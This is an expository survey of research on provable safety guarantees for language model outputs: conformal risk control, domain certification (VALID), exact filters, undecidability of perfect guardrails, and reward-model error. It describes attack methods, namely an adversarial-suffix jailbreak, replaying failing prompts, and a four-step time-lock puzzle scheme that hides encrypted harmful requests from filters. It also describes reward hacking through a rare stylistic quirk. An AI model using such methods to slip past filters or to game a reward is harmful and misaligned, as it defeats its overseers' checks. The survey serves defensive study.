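An average failure rate counts a mild insult the same as a vicious one. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends calibration to measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average harm over the worst share of prompts. People rate how harmful each reply is, while a program such as the toxicity scorer Detoxify gives a less expensive but unreliable score.

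For each calibration prompt, the model writes several replies and people rate them all. At a given threshold, the procedure keeps the replies with machine scores below it and records the worst human rating among them. It then computes the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it as long as the total stays below the target. In use, the system can return any reply that passes, and it declines to answer if none do.

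The theorem guarantees that the true CVaR is within the target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It requires bounded ratings and prompts drawn independently from the same population. It assumes nothing about the machine scorer, since a bad one only causes more refusals. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration prompts, and few of those prompts fall in the tail. With 1,000 prompts, the CVaR of the worst 1% is estimated from only ten of them. As in training on CVaR, a one-in-a-million catastrophe barely affects the CVaR.

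### Sampling from the high-confidence region

Researchers have also used calibration to reduce false statements. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) scores its confidence in each claim in a finished text and deletes the claims that fall below a calibrated threshold. The remaining text may be incoherent, particularly in a mathematical argument, where each step depends on the one before.

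Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, propose truncating the model's distribution instead. A second model estimates how likely each claim is to be correct given the earlier ones. The product of these estimates is the reply's score, and the system samples only from replies that score at least τ. In case no reply reaches τ, the system gives an "I don't know" reply 10% of the probability before truncation. If it samples 20 replies and all pass, it abstains 10% of the time. If only one passes, that reply's weight is 0.9/20 = 0.045, against 0.1 for abstaining, so the system abstains 69% of the time.

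Rescaling complicates calibration because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate. Suppose four of 20 replies pass and one is false. The system returns the false one 0.045/(0.1 + 0.18), or 16%, of the time. If a stricter threshold removes two correct replies, the error rate rises to 24%. The method therefore assigns each threshold the highest error rate found at that threshold or any stricter one, then applies the usual rule. The guarantee is exact for a system that draws 20 replies and samples from those that pass, but it holds for the true truncated distribution only as the number of draws grows.

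The researchers tested both methods with Llama-3.3-70B on short biographies and mathematics problems, and both kept errors within the target. In mathematics, deleting claims left very many answers incomplete once the target for correctness reached 60%. Truncation left fewer incomplete, and the answers it gave were complete more often as the target rose. For biographies, a language model judge preferred the truncated system's answers when refusals were excluded, but preferred the texts with claims deleted when refusals counted. Among biographies that were not refusals, a slightly smaller share was free of errors under truncation. A language model also supplied the labels, so the guarantee strictly covers what that model labels false.

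### When the prompts change

All three calibration methods and the calibrated limit on interfering with safe replies assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Suppose a filter always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1% of the calibration data, and never fails on any other. If that kind grows to half of the traffic, the failure rate rises from 1% to 50%, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed.

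If no prompt becomes more than r times as common, the new average failure rate is at most rα, by the same reasoning as for the quantilizer. Ordinary drift in what customers ask about might give a small r, but someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure and sends it a thousand times makes r very large. Weighted conformal methods can correct for a change in the prompts if the developer knows what the change is, but attackers don't tell the developer what they will send. Updating the model also breaks the assumption, because the labelled replies came from the old model.

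### A certificate for every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that holds for every prompt, including an attacker's. The aim is to keep a specialised assistant on its subject. In the paper's example, a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud but offers a five-point plan once the user adds a string of odd symbols.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is the capable model that answers users, and L(y|x) is the probability that it gives reply y to prompt x. G is a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never sees the prompt, so it gives each reply a fixed probability G(y). For each prompt, the program does the following:

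1. Draw a reply y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Return y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
3. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1. After T failures, abstain.

Let M be the complete system. Its bound is

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The chance of drawing y at least once in T tries is at most T × L(y|x). If L(y|x) exceeds 2^(kN) G(y), the program never returns y. Otherwise, the chance of returning y is at most T × 2^(kN) G(y), which proves the bound. This caps how far M can exceed a reference distribution, much as the quantilizer does, but here no prompt can influence the reference.

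Suppose k = 5 and the health guide gives a 20-token reply about tax fraud an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per token. With T = 1, no prompt can make the system give that exact reply with a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A 20-token health reply that averages 2⁻⁴ per token has a limit of 2²⁰, which has no effect because probabilities never exceed 1.

The threshold grows with length because the log ratio of the two models' probabilities does too. If L gives each token of a health reply a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, the log ratio rises by 1 bit per token. If L gives each token of an off-topic reply 0.1 and G gives it 0.01, the log ratio rises by 3.3 bits per token. A fixed threshold would eventually reject long health replies, but a threshold of 2 bits per token (k = 2) separates the two kinds of reply at any length.

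### What VALID achieved

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had two to eight billion parameters and the guides had 34 to 184 million. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic test texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three domains.

A long text usually has a tiny probability even without a limit, so the researchers also compared each limit with the probability that L gave the same text after an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the limit was at least a million times lower than L's probability for 99% of off-topic texts, and about 10²⁴ times lower for the median one. The threshold that best separated off-topic from on-topic texts, k = 5.35, rejected 99% of the former and 1% of the latter. At that threshold, the median limit was about 10¹⁹ times lower than L's probability.

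With stricter limits, VALID rejects more of the useful answers. The researchers set k so that every off-topic text in their test set had a limit of at most ε. They counted a medical question as correct only if L answered it correctly and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score was 73.4% without a limit, 66.7% with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

Each of these limits applies to one exact reply. Limiting the total probability of unwanted replies requires adding up the limits for every wording of every off-topic answer. Emde and colleagues consider this sum intractable because the set of unwanted replies is exponentially large and nobody can describe it precisely. Even if someone could compute the sum, it would probably be too large to be useful. For replies of 20 tokens with k = 5.35 and T = 1, it equals 2¹⁰⁷ times the guide's total probability for all unwanted 20-token replies.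 The sum falls below 1 only if that total is less than about 10⁻³², which is too much to expect of a small language model.

In the paper's example, a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year is supposed to need an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is right for one particular wording of an off-topic reply, but if a million wordings each have a limit of 10⁻⁹, their combined limit is one in a thousand, or more than 300,000 replies a year. The real rate may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

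A guide that ignores the prompt can also accept wrong answers. One trained on tax advice will accept "Once a year" because it is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, even when the user asked how often to shower. Small guides also may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite. Emde and colleagues therefore present VALID as a way to keep a model on its subject, and doubt that it could make the model's answers on that subject safe.

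### Exact rules

Constrained decoding gives every string that breaks its rule a probability of exactly zero, for every prompt and every model. This guarantee holds only if the rule and the program that enforces it are correct, and formal rules can describe only some unwanted outputs.

A filter on finished text can be just as exact if the forbidden strings form a known list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. A program that searched each reply for the secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, and every other defence eventually failed. That result alone shows only that the leak rate is probably below 0.02%. The better reason for confidence is that the program compares strings and no prompt can change how it does so, although this guarantee covers the secret only in its stored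 form.

### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

Some precisely defined rules cannot be enforced without errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output is forbidden. A ban on specific phrases is decidable, but a ban on code that would ever perform a harmful action is not, by a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result on what programs can determine about other programs.

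A perfect filter would provide a program for deciding whether any string is forbidden. The program would search through prompts and random seeds until the model produced the string, then check whether the filter blocked it. No such program exists for an undecidable policy, so a perfect filter is impossible, and any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

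Amer and colleagues note that if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists because there are finitely many outputs, although no general method can construct one for every length. They also note that the theorem sets no minimum on the average error. For any distribution over outputs, a finite list of strings covers all but a tiny share of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted strings on that list never passes a forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one.

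A developer can also enforce the policy with a monitor that checks each action before it happens. No program can determine in general whether some code will ever issue a refund, but the monitor can stop the refund when the code attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if the harmful actions are on a list and the monitor can observe and block every one.

### Filters that are too weak for the model

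A perfect filter might exist and still take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove results of this kind under cryptographic assumptions. The main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. It uses a time-lock puzzle, whose solution takes a long, fixed amount of computation to find unless one knows how the puzzle was made. The attack has four steps:

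1. The attacker makes a puzzle and, knowing the shortcut, solves it quickly.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key.
3. A small language model writes an innocent-looking prompt, with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of its usual random numbers.
4. The target model works out those numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

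The encrypted request looks random, so the prompt looks like an innocent one. A filter that runs much faster than the target model can't solve the puzzle in time to tell the difference. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much weaker than the model, and that there are many possible innocent prompts.

The theorem also shows only that some model defeats every fast filter, and that model is built to decode hidden requests. Ball and colleagues concede that the model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that had seemed artificial. The theorem doesn't cover systems that also check the reply. If the model answers in plain language, an output filter may still catch the answer.

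A second theorem covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. It shows that a model can be built whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The harm depends on a puzzle that would take exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run, so no user could decode it either. The theorem is meant for harm that appears only when someone acts on the output. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, as with a card number in digits.

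Both theorems concern filters outside the model. A probe like the one in Anthropic's production system reads the model's internal computations, possibly after the model has decoded a hidden request, so the prompt theorem does not rule it out. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety requires access to the model's internals, though it doesn't prove a probe would work.

### When low error on a reward isn't enough

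There is also a negative result for training against a learned reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a 2025 paper on when a reward model with a low average error leads to a good trained model. The paper calls a training dataset safe if *every* reward model within a given average error on that data leads to a trained model close to the best possible.

A dataset that covers every possible situation is safe if the permitted error is small enough. But that error has to shrink with the probability of the rarest situation in the dataset, which makes it unattainable in practice. For any fixed error, a dataset is unsafe if some bad behaviour is rare enough in it. A similar result holds when training penalises moving away from a reference model. If there are enough separate kinds of bad behaviour, no dataset is safe, because none can make them all common.

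Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers make up one in a million training examples, rating them excellent instead of terrible raises a reward model's average error by only 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training could then lead the chatbot to use that style all the time.

This is a worst-case result, because one bad reward model is enough to make the data count as unsafe, even if real training is unlikely to produce that model. Lukas notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. The result also depends on optimizing strongly for the reward. A lenient filter using the same faulty reward model would leave answers in cat emoji about as rare as before.
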